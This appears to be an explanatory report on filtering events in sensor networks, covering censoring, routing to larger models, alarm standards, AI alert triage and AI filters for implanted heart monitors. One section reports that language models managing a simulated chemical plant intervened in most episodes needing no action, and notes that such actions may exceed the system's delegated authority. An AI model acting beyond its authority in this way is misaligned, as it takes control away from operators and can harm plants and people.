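If a passing lorry shakes both a sensor on a motor and another on the floor beside it, the floor reading can show that the jump on the motor is harmless. What the motor reading indicates therefore depends on the floor reading, which the motor's node doesn't have. The proof that the best no-send region is a single interval no longer holds, and He and Varshney write that finding the best region is quite difficult even for bell-curve noise. They still use a single interval, and the control module accounts for the dependence when it combines the reports. In their simulations, this detected events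 much better than treating the nodes as independent.

Even the best censoring rule loses some accuracy compared with sending everything. *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Sriranga, Nagananda and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to avoid this loss. The nodes with the clearest readings send first, and the control module signals the rest to stop once their answers can no longer change the result. With many nodes and a strong signal, this saves about half the messages with no loss of accuracy.

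However, that figure assumes an event is present half the time. Suppose 100 nodes each answer yes or no, and the control module declares an event once it has eleven yeses. It needs about 90 noes to rule one out. Where events are very rare, the method would therefore save about a tenth of the messages, while censoring with a 1% cap saves 99%. The method would also require every node to keep its receiver on to catch the signal to stop.

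### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A node can also send its uncertain readings to a larger model on a gateway or in a data centre, which researchers call hierarchical inference. *The Case for Hierarchical Deep Learning Inference at the Network Edge* (Al-Atat, Moothedath and colleagues, 2023) applies this to recordings of motor bearings. Sending one detailed vibration stream from each of 100 machines would require 76.8 megabits a second in total. The local rule averages 4,096 samples and sends the batch only if the average exceeds 0.07. A large neural network then identifies which of nine faults the bearing has. The local rule separated healthy bearings from faulty ones perfectly, but the researchers chose 0.07 by looking at the same recordings, and the faults were artificial.

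Most readings are harder to sort than that, so the local model has to produce a confidence value along with its answer. Al-Atat and colleagues set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of an upload at β, a number between 0 and 1. It follows that the node should upload a reading when

chance that the local answer is wrong > β + chance that the remote answer is wrong

If an upload is a tenth as bad as a mistake and the remote model is wrong 5% of the time, the node should upload whenever the local answer has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed fire and a false alarm rarely are.

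It also depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the local model is to be wrong, and small models are often confident and wrong. Crista, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hierarchical Inference with Tabular Foundation Models*, tested routing on six public data streams. On average, the local method alone was right 70.7% of the time and the large remote model 95.3%. Uploading the third of readings that the local method was least certain about gave 85.7%, or about 60% of the possible improvement. Most of the remaining errors were in readings the node kept. The averages imply that at least one in seven of its confident answers was wrong, and in a real network nobody would have rechecked them. The local method also received the correct answer after every prediction, which rarely happens with sensors in the field.

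Running two models can use more energy than running one. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (Ahuja, 2026) shows that, for language models, no confidence threshold makes routing worthwhile if the local model is too expensive relative to the remote one. If a local run uses 40% as much energy as a remote one, the node has to settle more than 40% of readings itself to save energy. Most sensors can easily do that because most of their readings are uneventful. The exceptions are nodes with heavy models and low-energy radio links, such as the small cameras described earlier.

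A neighbouring node may have the missing information too. *A Framework for Hybrid Collective Inference in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2026) describes nodes that fetch a neighbour's data when the expected resource use is lower than that of going straight to the server. If an upload uses 10 times the resources of fetching a neighbour's data, trying the neighbour first uses less on average when its data has more than a 10% chance of making the upload unnecessary.

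### DAT: routing for traffic cameras

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAT*, built a routing system that looks for traffic accidents. The cameras send all their footage unfiltered to a nearby server, which acts as a gateway and runs both of the system's models. A small object detector checks each frame. If its highest confidence score reaches a threshold, the server draws boxes around the suspicious objects and passes the picture to a large vision-language model. This model takes in pictures and text and writes a short report that includes how severe the accident looks. The server sends the report to the cloud first and adds pictures as bandwidth allows.

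The researchers compared DAT with a smaller vision-language model running alone at the edge and a large one running alone in the cloud. They tested the edge-only model only on still images, where it found most accidents but also flagged 26% of normal images. The table compares DAT with the cloud-only model. Recall is the share of real events found, or 100% minus the miss rate.

| Test | Measure | Cloud only | DAT |
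|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic images | Recall | under 54% | 96.4% |
| | Upload | about 55 MB | 23.9 MB |
| Accident videos | Average time to first alert | 4.3 s | 3.0 s |
| Industrial videos | Recall | 11.6% | 35.6% |
| | False alarm rate | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| | Upload | 720 MB | 20 MB |
| | Delay that 95% of alerts stay within | 2.1 s | 3.7 s |

DAT's higher accuracy probably comes mainly from extra training and the boxes, while routing provides the saving. Sending a large model fewer pictures is unlikely to make it more accurate. Guo and colleagues had trained DAT's large model further on accident images, but the cloud-only baseline appears to be the standard version. In a separate test, this extra training raised the standard model's accuracy at judging severity from 75% to 84%, and adding the boxes raised it to 99%. GPT-5 reached 98% with the boxes and no extra training.

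That saving is large on video, where most frames are empty. DAT ran the large model on 14% as many frames as the cloud-only system, and it uploaded 96% to 99% less data than the three systems it was compared with. These figures exclude the footage sent from the cameras to the server. But DAT found only 65% of accidents within two seconds of the right moment. A competing system that used the large model six times as often found slightly more. Accidents that the small detector doesn't flag never reach the large model.

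The industrial test was harder still, and DAT missed nearly two thirds of the anomalies. Only 12% of its flags were correct. The cloud-only system did worse on both measures, so a larger model can't always be relied on to correct a smaller one's mistakes.

Sending the text first made alerts faster. When many events arrived at once over a connection with a quarter of the usual bandwidth, DAT's text alerts took about 0.05 seconds to send, compared with 0.63 seconds for alerts always sent as a boxed picture. Sending only text would have been just as fast, but people would have had no picture to check. With DAT, 98% of the pictures arrived within half a second.

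### Acting without waiting for a person

*Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) reviews farm systems in which a node without enough memory for the full model sends data to a nearby computer, which returns a decision to the local controller. This works for irrigation, where a delay of a few seconds hardly matters, but the controller still needs a safe default for when the link fails. If a danger develops too quickly for this exchange, the node has to act on its own.

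Whether it should act depends on two costs. Let W be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, D the extra damage from waiting when the fault is real, and p the probability that it is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and waiting has one of p × D, so the node should act when

p > W / (W + D)

Suppose stopping a pump for no reason costs $500 and waiting for an operator while a bearing seizes costs $20,000. The node should then stop the pump if the chance of a fault is above 2.4%.

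This threshold is harder to reach than it sounds because faults are rare. Suppose one reading in 100,000 comes from a failing bearing, and the node from the earlier example gets a reading of 4. The likelihood ratio is about 1,800, but the chance of a fault is only 1.8%, so the pump should keep running. If the next reading is also 4 and its noise is independent, the chance rises to 97%. Because one more second of data can change the estimate this much, a node should usually wait for it unless the damage would happen within that second.

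The harm from a wrong action depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action. Measuring faster or saving the raw signal uses a little battery and memory, so even weak evidence justifies it. NOAA's recorders, for example, switch to event mode even though some triggers are not tsunamis. A bear deterrent like the one on the Tibetan Plateau does little harm if it scares away a yak by mistake.

Whether stopping a motor can be undone depends on what the motor drives. A fan can restart in a minute, but if the motor drives a cooling pump, the batch it was cooling may be ruined by then. Someone can reopen a valve, but closing it too fast on a long water pipe can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. Releasing fire-suppression gas or cutting power to a hospital ward can do irreversible harm, so these actions need much stronger evidence, preferably from more than one sensor.

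Engineers can also choose a milder action. A node could slow the motor instead of stopping it, or alert the operator and stop the motor only if nobody objects within 30 seconds. The delay lets a person catch a false alarm, and the motor still stops if the operator is away.

### What silence can mean

The control module may receive nothing from a node for at least four reasons: everything is normal, the node is dead, its messages are not getting through, or its detector has scored a real fault as normal. The module cannot distinguish these cases from the silence alone.

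Theorists often treat silence as useful information. *A novel semantic-functional approach for multiuser event-trigger communication* (2022) relies on this idea, and *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation* (2016) makes the same point, assuming that no message is ever lost. In the worked example with the 1% cap, a healthy node is silent for 99% of readings and a node with a fault for 25%, so each silence cuts the odds of a fault by a factor of four. If the network loses 10% of messages, the factor drops to three, and if it loses half, to 1.6. Silence from a dead node is not evidence against a fault, and can even be a sign of trouble, since a motor that catches fire may melt the sensor's cable before any alert gets out.

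In *Remote State Estimation with Stochastic Event-triggered Sensor Schedule in the Presence of Packet Drops*, Xu, Mo and Xie (2018) worked out how a receiver should interpret silence when messages can be lost. Each silence could mean a withheld reading or a lost message, so the number of possible histories doubles with every silence and exceeds a million after 20. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, so they propose approximations. Their method assumes that the receiver knows the loss rate and that losses occur at random, but real outages tend to last.

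*Model-Based Event-Triggered Control over Lossy Networks* (2020) points out that without acknowledgements, a sending node can't tell whether its message arrived. According to NOAA's *DART*, the seafloor recorder tries up to three times to get an acknowledgement from its buoy. Retrying helps with a brief disturbance but not with a buoy that has broken loose or sunk.

False alarms help reveal dead nodes, so the fewer a filter lets through, the longer a dead node can go unnoticed. A working node that takes one reading a second and sends 1% of its normal readings has only a 1% chance of staying silent for eight minutes, so a longer silence almost certainly means a problem. If engineers tune the same node to send one false alarm a day, they need more than four days of silence to be equally sure.

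Engineers solve this with heartbeats, small regular messages that show a node is still working. Sending one every minute over the LTE-M mobile-phone link would drain two AA batteries in 12 days. Sending one every hour would stretch that to two years, but a node could then be dead for an hour before anyone could notice.

Lost heartbeats also cause false alarms. If 10,000 nodes each send one heartbeat an hour and 5% are lost at random, 12,000 go missing every day. Waiting for three missing in a row cuts the false alarms to about 30 a day, but adds a delay of about three hours. A missing heartbeat doesn't show whether the node has died or lost its connection, although if every node behind one gateway goes quiet at once, the gateway is the likely cause.

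A heartbeat proves only that the processor, the radio and the link work. A vibration sensor that has fallen off its motor can keep sending heartbeats for years. Including real measurements in the heartbeat helps. NOAA's *Tsunami Detection* describes the routine water levels as a check on the system's health. Those levels should rise and fall with the tide, so a flat line would reveal a stuck sensor. A vibration node could likewise include its average vibration level, which shouldn't be near zero while the motor is running. But if a cracked bearing still vibrates at an ordinary level and the detector scores it as normal, the heartbeat looks the same as one from a healthy machine.

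## How does a control module choose what an operator sees?

Even accurate sensors produce far too many false alarms when there are thousands of them. If each of the factory's 10,000 vibration sensors decides once a minute whether something is wrong, they make 14.4 million decisions a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they raise about 14,400 false alarms a day, or ten a minute, while the factory has perhaps one real fault a day. If each sensor catches 95% of faults, only about one alarm in 15,000 is real.

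The control module can filter out false alarms better than a higher threshold would, because it receives reports from many sensors and has access to the plant's layout and operating state. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to seven a day would also cut detection from 95% to 44%.

### Agreement between sensors

Suppose engineers mount the sensors in 5,000 pairs, with both sensors of a pair on the same bearing, and the module passes on a report only if both flag a fault in the same minute. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm once in a million decisions (0.001 × 0.001). The pairs make 7.2 million decisions a day, so about seven false alarms a day get through. Both sensors catch a real fault about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Pairing also means that 10,000 sensors cover only 5,000 bearings.

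Groups of three, in which at least two must agree, detect more faults but cover even fewer bearings. Errors are assumed to be independent in every row of the table except the last.

| Rule | False alarms a day | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor flags | 14,400 | 95% |
| Any sensor flags, higher threshold | 7 | 44% |
| Both sensors of a pair flag | 7 | 90% |
| Two sensors out of three flag | 14 | 99% |
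| Both sensors of a pair flag, and a tenth of false flags have a shared cause | 730 | 90% |

The last row is more realistic because a storm can shake both sensors of a pair, and a dip in a shared power supply can corrupt both readings. If just one false flag in ten has such a cause, the number of false alarms rises a hundredfold. These alarms also arrive together, so a power dip that corrupts the readings of 500 pairs gives the operator 500 alarms in the same minute. Adding a third sensor on the same supply wouldn't help much, but a temperature sensor with its own battery would help more because fewer problems could affect it and the original pair at once.

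Google's earthquake warning system, which uses the motion sensors in Android phones, shows how well agreement among sensors can work and how it fails. Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) reports that only three of roughly 1,300 events that triggered alerts were false. Two were thunderstorms whose thunder shook many phones in one area, and the third was a mass notification that made phones vibrate. Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* reports another false alert, which Google blamed on offshore activity near São Paulo.

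Agreement between several models is weaker evidence if they all read the same data. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Network for Industrial IoT Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes a design in which five detectors, two of them isolation forests, vote on each anomaly. Voting can correct errors specific to one model, but if a sensor has come loose, all five receive the same bad readings.

If a control module reports a fault only when both sensors on a bearing detect it, the operator won't see faults that only one sensor can pick up. If one of the sensors fails, the operator won't see any faults on that bearing, so the module should report a lasting disagreement between the sensors as a separate problem.

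Averaging over an area also hides local faults. The design by Townsend and colleagues first checks the average of a large map cell and examines the seven or so smaller cells inside it only if that average looks abnormal. This cut the number of evaluations by 99.7%. But if one small cell is three standard deviations above normal and the other six are normal, the average rises by only 1.1 of its own standard deviations, assuming the cells vary independently. Townsend and colleagues want to filter out small, flickering anomalies as noise, but in a factory a local anomaly can be a real fault, such as a cracked bearing.

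### Grouping, ranking and suppressing

One fault often sets off many alarms. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* gives the example of a pump that stops unexpectedly, which can trigger alarms for pump failure, low flow and low pressure. With a map of how the machines connect, the module can group the three alarms by cause and show one alarm that names the pump. The operator then doesn't see the separate alarms or the order in which they arrived. If a pipe is also leaking, the low-pressure alarm that would have revealed the leak looks like another effect of the stopped pump.

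The module can also name the wrong cause. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested several ways of finding the device responsible for simulated faults in a telecom network. A one-line rule that selects the device with the earliest critical alarm was right in 65% of 200 incidents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was right in 60%, or 62.5% when it could look up connections and recent changes. The sample is too small to show which of these methods is most accurate.

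All three failed in each of the 12 incidents in which a whole site lost power, because they ranked only devices that had sent alarms, and a site without power sends none. Two programs that traced connections back from the alarming devices could name a silent site. One was right in all 12 incidents and the other in 10. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru designed both programs and the simulator, so the results may overstate how well the programs work. Still, a factory whose sensors share power supplies would have the same problem, and a module there should consider missing heartbeats when it groups alarms.

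Removing repeats is simpler. A reading that hovers around its threshold can set off the same alarm repeatedly, a problem called chattering. Dunn and Sands, in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, mention reports of more than 100,000 chattering alarms a day. One remedy is a deadband, so that an alarm that starts at 80 degrees clears only when the temperature falls to, say, 79. Another is an off-delay, which keeps the alarm active until the reading has stayed normal for some time, such as 60 seconds, so that a burst becomes one alarm.

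The operator doesn't see how many times an event repeated or when. A connector that cuts out twice in a minute looks the same as one that cuts out fifty times, unless the module displays a counter. Some systems also have a cooldown after an alarm, during which they ignore new detections. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire detector with a cooldown for each location, which could hide a second fire in the same place.

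The module then ranks the remaining alarms by urgency. An anomaly score measures how unusual a reading is, which can have little to do with how urgent the problem is or where it started. In one set of system failures in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026), the component that caused the failure was among the flagged ones in 99% of incidents but had the highest score in only 8%. According to Dunn and Sands, some control systems had a built-in rule similar to ranking by anomaly score, which gave higher priority to readings further from normal.

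Dunn and Sands recommend ranking anomalies by the harm the operator can still prevent and the time left to prevent it. A tank that will overflow in five minutes should come before a bearing that will fail next month, even if the bearing sounds very unusual.

Ranking alarms hides none of them from an operator who reads the whole list, but low-ranked alarms may arrive late. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a particle detector that notifies staff of critical alarms at any hour but holds notifications of non-critical ones until business hours. A non-critical alarm at six on a Friday evening could wait 62 hours. *Doberman* (2026), a control system for physics experiments, raises the level of an alarm that nobody clears, so that it can reach experts as well as the people on shift.

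Delaying an alert until an anomaly persists filters out brief disturbances. A network-traffic monitor in *Closing the Loop* (2026) raises an alert after three abnormal time windows in a row and clears it after five normal ones and at least 180 seconds. If the factory's sensors used the same three-in-a-row rule and their errors were independent, the whole factory would have one false alarm about every ten weeks. But the operator would never hear of an event that ends within a minute, such as a loose bolt striking a fan casing, and every lasting fault would have at least two more minutes to do damage.

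Some alarms mean nothing in certain plant states. Dunn and Sands cite a survey in which about 30% of stale alarms (those active for more than a day) came from equipment that was off because nobody needed it. A module can suppress a pump's low-flow alarm whenever the pump is off, but if the control system wrongly lists a running pump as off, this rule would hide a real loss of flow. Suppressing every alarm from idle motors is even riskier, because it would hide a motor that is at 60 degrees after standing still all night.

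Finally, some events should bypass the filter. A gas leak may be too dangerous for the module to wait for a second sensor or a third reading, and ICARUS sends its critical alarms straight to Fermilab's dispatch centre as well as to its own staff. Alarms that bypass the filter lack the supporting evidence it would have gathered, so more of them will be false. Bypass rules therefore have to be rare or apply only to very reliable sensors. If 100 of the 10,000 vibration sensors bypassed the filter, they would raise 144 false alarms a day, or six an hour.

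### What the alarm standards require

An operator can comfortably handle about six alarms an hour, according to Dunn and Sands. They chair the committee behind ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA), and led work on its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA's 2009 standard in 2014, and ISA then used the IEC version as the starting point for its own revision.

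That revision, ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is still the latest American edition, although the standards body ANSI's web shop labels it "historical". The current international edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made minor technical changes based on the American one. Many plants use EEMUA 191, an older guide. Its fourth edition appeared in late 2024 with new material on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

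Both standards define an alarm as an audible or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. exida's *Alarm Management* explains that this excludes messages for maintenance technicians and notices that a valve has closed as planned. Most anomalies in a sensor network therefore don't qualify as alarms. For example, a bearing that will need replacing next month belongs on a maintenance list. Dunn and Sands write that plants often remove half of their existing alarms after checking them against the definition.

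Target alarm rates apply to each operator because they depend on how much one person can handle over a shift. Dunn and Sands consider fewer than six alarms an hour very likely acceptable, 12 about the most an operator can manage and more than 30 very likely too many, though they note that not everyone agrees with these numbers. Emerson, which sells control systems, publishes somewhat looser limits, with a target of fewer than 12 an hour and action needed above 18. At 600 alarms an hour, the unfiltered factory would need at least 50 operators to meet even Emerson's target.

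An hourly average can hide alarm floods. Chemical Engineering defines a flood as starting when more than ten new alarms occur in ten minutes and ending when fewer than five do. Poorly performing systems commonly peak above 250 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. If 250 alarms came in one such burst and the rest of the day were silent, the average would be 10.4 an hour, well within Emerson's target. The same table therefore includes a separate target of less than 1% of the time in flood.

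Suppressed alarms need regular review because people forget about them. An operator can shelve an alarm, which hides it until the system brings it back. Staff can also take an alarm out of service while an instrument awaits repair, and Dunn and Sands warn that such an alarm may stay suppressed for years. They want plants to review the most frequently shelved alarms and those out of service. IEC devotes a section of its standard to unauthorized suppression. Pipeline rules in the US Code of Federal Regulations require companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms, or manual values left in place longer than maintenance required.

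A review of suppressed alarms also needs records. *The Array Control and Data Acquisition software* (2026) describes an alarm system for a telescope array that lets operators shelve alarms and stores alarms locally for up to six months. But such a review covers only events that reached the alarm system, so it would miss a real fault if a node scored it as normal and didn't report it.

### How an alert budget can hide a rise in events

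A target rate can turn into a fixed limit on the number of alarms that the module may show. Suppose it shows the 20 highest-scoring reports each day. On an ordinary day it receives 200 reports, two of which describe real faults. Then a bad batch of grease starts damaging bearings, and the number of real faults rises to 60. The operator still gets 20 alarms. Even if all 20 are real, the other 40 faults stay hidden, and a chart of daily alarms shows no change.

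If the real faults scored highest, an operator who checks every alarm would notice that nearly all of them were now real. Otherwise, the operator wouldn't have even that clue. The module can make the rise visible by also showing how many reports it withheld and the score of the last one it let through. In this example, the number withheld would jump from 180 to 238.

A node can have its own hidden limit on how many readings it flags. If it keeps recalculating its threshold to flag the top 0.1% of recent readings, it will flag one or two a day whether the bearing it monitors is healthy or failing.

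Alarm-rate targets don't require such a cap. Dunn and Sands use the average rate, typically over a month, to judge whether an alarm system works well. If a plant exceeds the target, its engineers should find out why, because hiding the excess alarms would lower the average without fixing the problem.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The module can also ask a person to check a report before it becomes an alarm. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the probability p that the report is real and on three costs: M for missing a fault, F for a false alarm and C for the check. If the check always gives the right answer, the expected costs are

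suppress: p × M

raise an alarm: (1 − p) × F

check: C

Checking is therefore cheapest when p is between C/M and 1 − C/F. In the earlier pump example, a missed fault cost $20,000 and a needless stop cost $500. If a technician's check costs $20, the module should suppress reports with less than a 0.1% chance of being real, raise an alarm for those above 96%, and send a technician to check the rest.

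A flag from one vibration sensor has about a 0.007% chance of being real, so the module should suppress it. When both sensors in an independent pair flag, the chance is about 11%, and a technician should look. This leads to about eight checks a day, costing $160 in total.

Learned deferral takes into account that people make mistakes too, and that some cases are harder for them than others. The model trains on past cases that include both the correct answer and the person's answer, and it learns to hand over the cases that the person is more likely than the model to get right. These aren't always the cases where the model is least certain, since a noisy recording may be as hard for the technician as for the model. The method also needs correct answers for suppressed reports, which most filters never collect.

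Engineers can also put a statistical limit on what the model suppresses. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) used a model to retain, suppress or defer each heart alarm. Their method keeps the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence. With a limit of 5%, it silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. Adding a learned measure of reliability did not improve the guarantee.

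Such a limit is useful in their data, where 29% of the alarms are genuine, but it wouldn't be for the factory's raw flags. Only one in 15,000 of those is real, so a module could suppress them all and stay far below 5%. A limit on the miss rate would prevent that.

### Language models that sort alarms

A language model can read an alarm together with logs, manuals and measurements from other equipment, and then close it or pass it on. Most of the 2026 tests of this use computer-security alerts, which, like sensor alarms, are numerous and mostly false. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), existing automated systems have not reliably kept both missed attacks and needless escalations low. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested two leading 2025 models on 100 alerts, half of them real. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026),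 ordinary software first reduced 422,509 simulated events a day to 85 alerts, which a language model then judged.

Two studies are closer to industry, although both looked for cyberattacks rather than worn machinery. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) had Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, search simulated power-grid records. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) consulted a language model about industrial control data only when simpler rules found something suspicious.

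| Test | Real events missed | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| *Detect, Repair and Audit*, agent without examples | 9 of 18 | – |
| *Detect, Repair and Audit*, agent with examples | 4 of 18 | – |
| *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* | – | 0 in a run of 1,400 time windows |

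The miss rates range from zero to a half, so they depend heavily on the task and on the system around the model. The best scores come from the easiest mix of alerts. GPT-5 forwarded none of 50 false alerts, but a model with a false alarm rate of almost 6% would also forward none one time in 20. At that rate, it would still forward more than 800 of the factory's 14,400 daily false alarms. In the industrial control data, an isolation forest wrongly flagged 273 windows, while the language-model system wrongly flagged none. That is a large improvement, but the data include only four attacks, which is too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate.

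In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the language model closed every alert for 17 attack cases that the software had detected. Invented evidence didn't cause these mistakes, since the model never cited an event that wasn't there. Running the model twice wouldn't have helped either, because the two runs didn't act as independent sensors. With randomness switched off, the second run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. A deferral rule did help. It let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and its risk estimate was below 0.9, which recovered 6 of the 17 cases but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

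In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) let language models act on the alarms of a simulated chemical plant. The models could adjust settings within limits, switch on ready-made protective controls or do nothing. The plant tripped (shut down automatically for safety) in 15 of 39 episodes with only basic automatic control. It never tripped with Claude Sonnet 5 at high reasoning effort. Across all four model configurations, it tripped in 3 of 156 episodes.

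A fixed table of rules also kept the plant running, but it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes, while Sonnet 5 named it at least once in all 15. An operator could use such a diagnosis, but *ADMITBench* (2026) notes that an action based on a correct diagnosis may still break procedure or exceed the system's delegated authority.

The models were much worse at leaving the plant alone. They intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that required no action. Only one of these episodes ended in a trip, so the simulated plant tolerated most unnecessary interventions. A module that called an operator this often for no reason would be a poor filter.

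Alhazmi also limited the models to 12 calls per 48-hour episode. Routine checks every two hours can use up those calls in one day, leaving none for a later alarm.

The models worked from a summary of the plant's measurements that gave the target for the product's composition and the measured value, but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 did nothing in any of three runs, and the composition ended up 13.6 percentage points off target. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the composition in all three runs.

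## How much work does filtering save, and how many real events does it lose?

The best evidence on both questions comes from heart monitors implanted under the skin. A sensor detects events, an AI filter rejects some of them, and a person reviews the rest. In some studies, doctors also checked the events the filter rejected. All four heart-monitor studies described here that counted the real events lost have at least one author employed by the company that makes the filter.

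### From the implant to the clinic

Doctors implant cardiac monitors smaller than an AAA battery to look for the cause of fainting or of an unexplained stroke. Each implant is a node that continuously monitors the heart's electrical signal and flags episodes by fixed rules. *Improved diagnostic performance of insertable cardiac monitors by an artificial intelligence-based algorithm* (Crespin, Rosier and colleagues, 2024) describes these rules for three Medtronic models. By default, these models flag a pause after three seconds without a heartbeat and a slow rhythm when beats come more than two seconds apart. They flag atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, when the gaps between beats vary erratically over two minutes.

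The implant stores a short recording of each flagged episode, and a transmitter in the patient's home sends it to the manufacturer's server. An AI filter on that server or another company's platform serves as the control module and labels each recording as probably real or probably false. The operator, a nurse, technician or doctor, then reviews the recordings.

The rules are deliberately sensitive, so extra beats, electrical noise or a weak signal can trigger them. Crespin and colleagues cite research in which 46% to 86% of detections were false, depending on why the patient had the implant.

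### What SmartECG rejected

*Implantable cardiac monitors* (Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested SmartECG, a filter made by Biotronik, on 61,517 recordings from 368 patients. The filter labelled 42.8% of the recordings false. If reviewers ignored those, they would see 84 recordings per patient per year instead of 147. The filter rejected 86% of supposed pauses but only 29% of supposed slow rhythms.

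The researchers also timed nine reviewers at five hospitals, who took 34 seconds per recording on average. At that speed, the filter would cut the work from 83 to 48 minutes per patient per year. But review speed ranged from 27 to 150 recordings an hour across the hospitals, so the time saved would vary just as widely.

To count the losses, the researchers picked 500 recordings for each of four types of arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm). A board of three physicians judged 708 of the 2,000 to be real, and SmartECG had rejected 15 of these, or 2.1%. Because 15 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.5%.

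A sample with equal numbers of each type doesn't match what the implants send, so the researchers multiplied each type's loss rate by that type's share of all recordings and added up the results.

| Type | Real in the sample | Rejected | Share of all recordings | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 114 | 5 (4.4%) | 36.1% | 1.58% |
| Slow rhythm | 279 | 6 (2.2%) | 34.9% | 0.75% |
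| Fast rhythm | 230 | 4 (1.7%) | 13.1% | 0.23% |
| Pause | 85 | 0 | 12.2% | 0 |
| Types that SmartECG doesn't judge | – | – | 3.6% | 0 |
| Total | 708 | 15 (2.1%) | 100% | 2.56% |

The estimate rises to 2.6% because the filter does worst on atrial fibrillation, which is more common in practice than in the sample. Strictly, the weights should be each type's share of real arrhythmias rather than of all recordings, many of which are false. Estimating those shares from the sample gives about 2.5%, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

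The same estimate implies that about one in 50 rejected recordings showed a real arrhythmia. The clinics would lose roughly one such recording for every half hour of work saved.

Most of the affected patients would probably still have received a diagnosis. In 12 of the 15, the filter correctly recognised the same type of arrhythmia either earlier or within three days. In another, it rejected a slow rhythm but let through a pause on the same day. For the other two, it processed no further recordings of that type before the study ended.

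The figure for atrial fibrillation is the least certain because it is based on five rejected recordings, and the first two physicians disagreed about 43 of the 500 recordings of that type. Biotronik paid for the study, and one of its employees wrote the first draft.

### How much work filters save in everyday use

*Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter in routine use at four NHS hospitals in Scotland. It compared alerts from the same 445 patients before and after the filter, Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, was switched on in May 2025. The filter assesses only pauses and atrial fibrillation, and it always lets some potentially important episodes through. The researchers work for Scottish hospitals and an innovation hub.

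Staff saw 2,509 alerts, 41% fewer than the 4,261 they saw the year before. The filter accounts for only 57% of that drop. It suppressed 1,007 alerts, so without it staff would have seen 3,516, which is still 745 fewer than the year before. The filter itself therefore cut the number of alerts by 29%.

A shorter second period may explain much of the rest. The paper reports 12 months of data from each side of 25 May 2025, but it came out on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months later. If the second period lasted ten months, an unchanged alert rate would have produced about 3,550 alerts, almost exactly the number the implants sent.

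Changes in a few patients could also have affected the total, because 7% of patients (about 31 people) produced over 90% of alerts. At one hospital, staff saw more alerts after the change, even though the filter removed 31 alerts. Adjusting the implants of these patients might save as much work as the filter.

Alexander and colleagues estimate that the filter saved 185 to 218 hours a year, based on published estimates of 11 to 13 minutes per alert. At the 34 seconds per recording that Bisignani and colleagues measured, reviewing 1,007 recordings would take less than ten hours. The longer estimates cover handling a whole transmission, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But because they differ twentyfold, the number of alerts is much better evidence of the work saved than the number of hours.

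The Scottish study didn't measure lost events or patients' health. Medtronic made the implant that nearly all of these patients had, and the company's own *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* reports that the filter keeps 98.2% of real atrial fibrillation alerts and 99.9% of real pause alerts. If those figures are right, the filter would hide 18 of every 1,000 real atrial fibrillation alerts from staff.

A larger American study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025), compared patients with different implants, using data on 19,320 patients from 140 clinics. A clinic with 600 patients would receive 2,110 unneeded alerts a year if they all had Medtronic's newer implant with AccuRhythm, and 5,078 if they all had the other implants. Some of this 58.5% difference may come from the implants or the patients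 rather than the filter. The difference was 50% when the comparison included only older Medtronic implants.

The researchers didn't count SmartECG as a filter because it only labels recordings, whereas AccuRhythm hides them from staff. They didn't measure how many real events AccuRhythm hid. Two authors work for Medtronic, which also paid the publication fee. Two others own shares in Octagos Health, which supplied the data and decided which alerts were unneeded.

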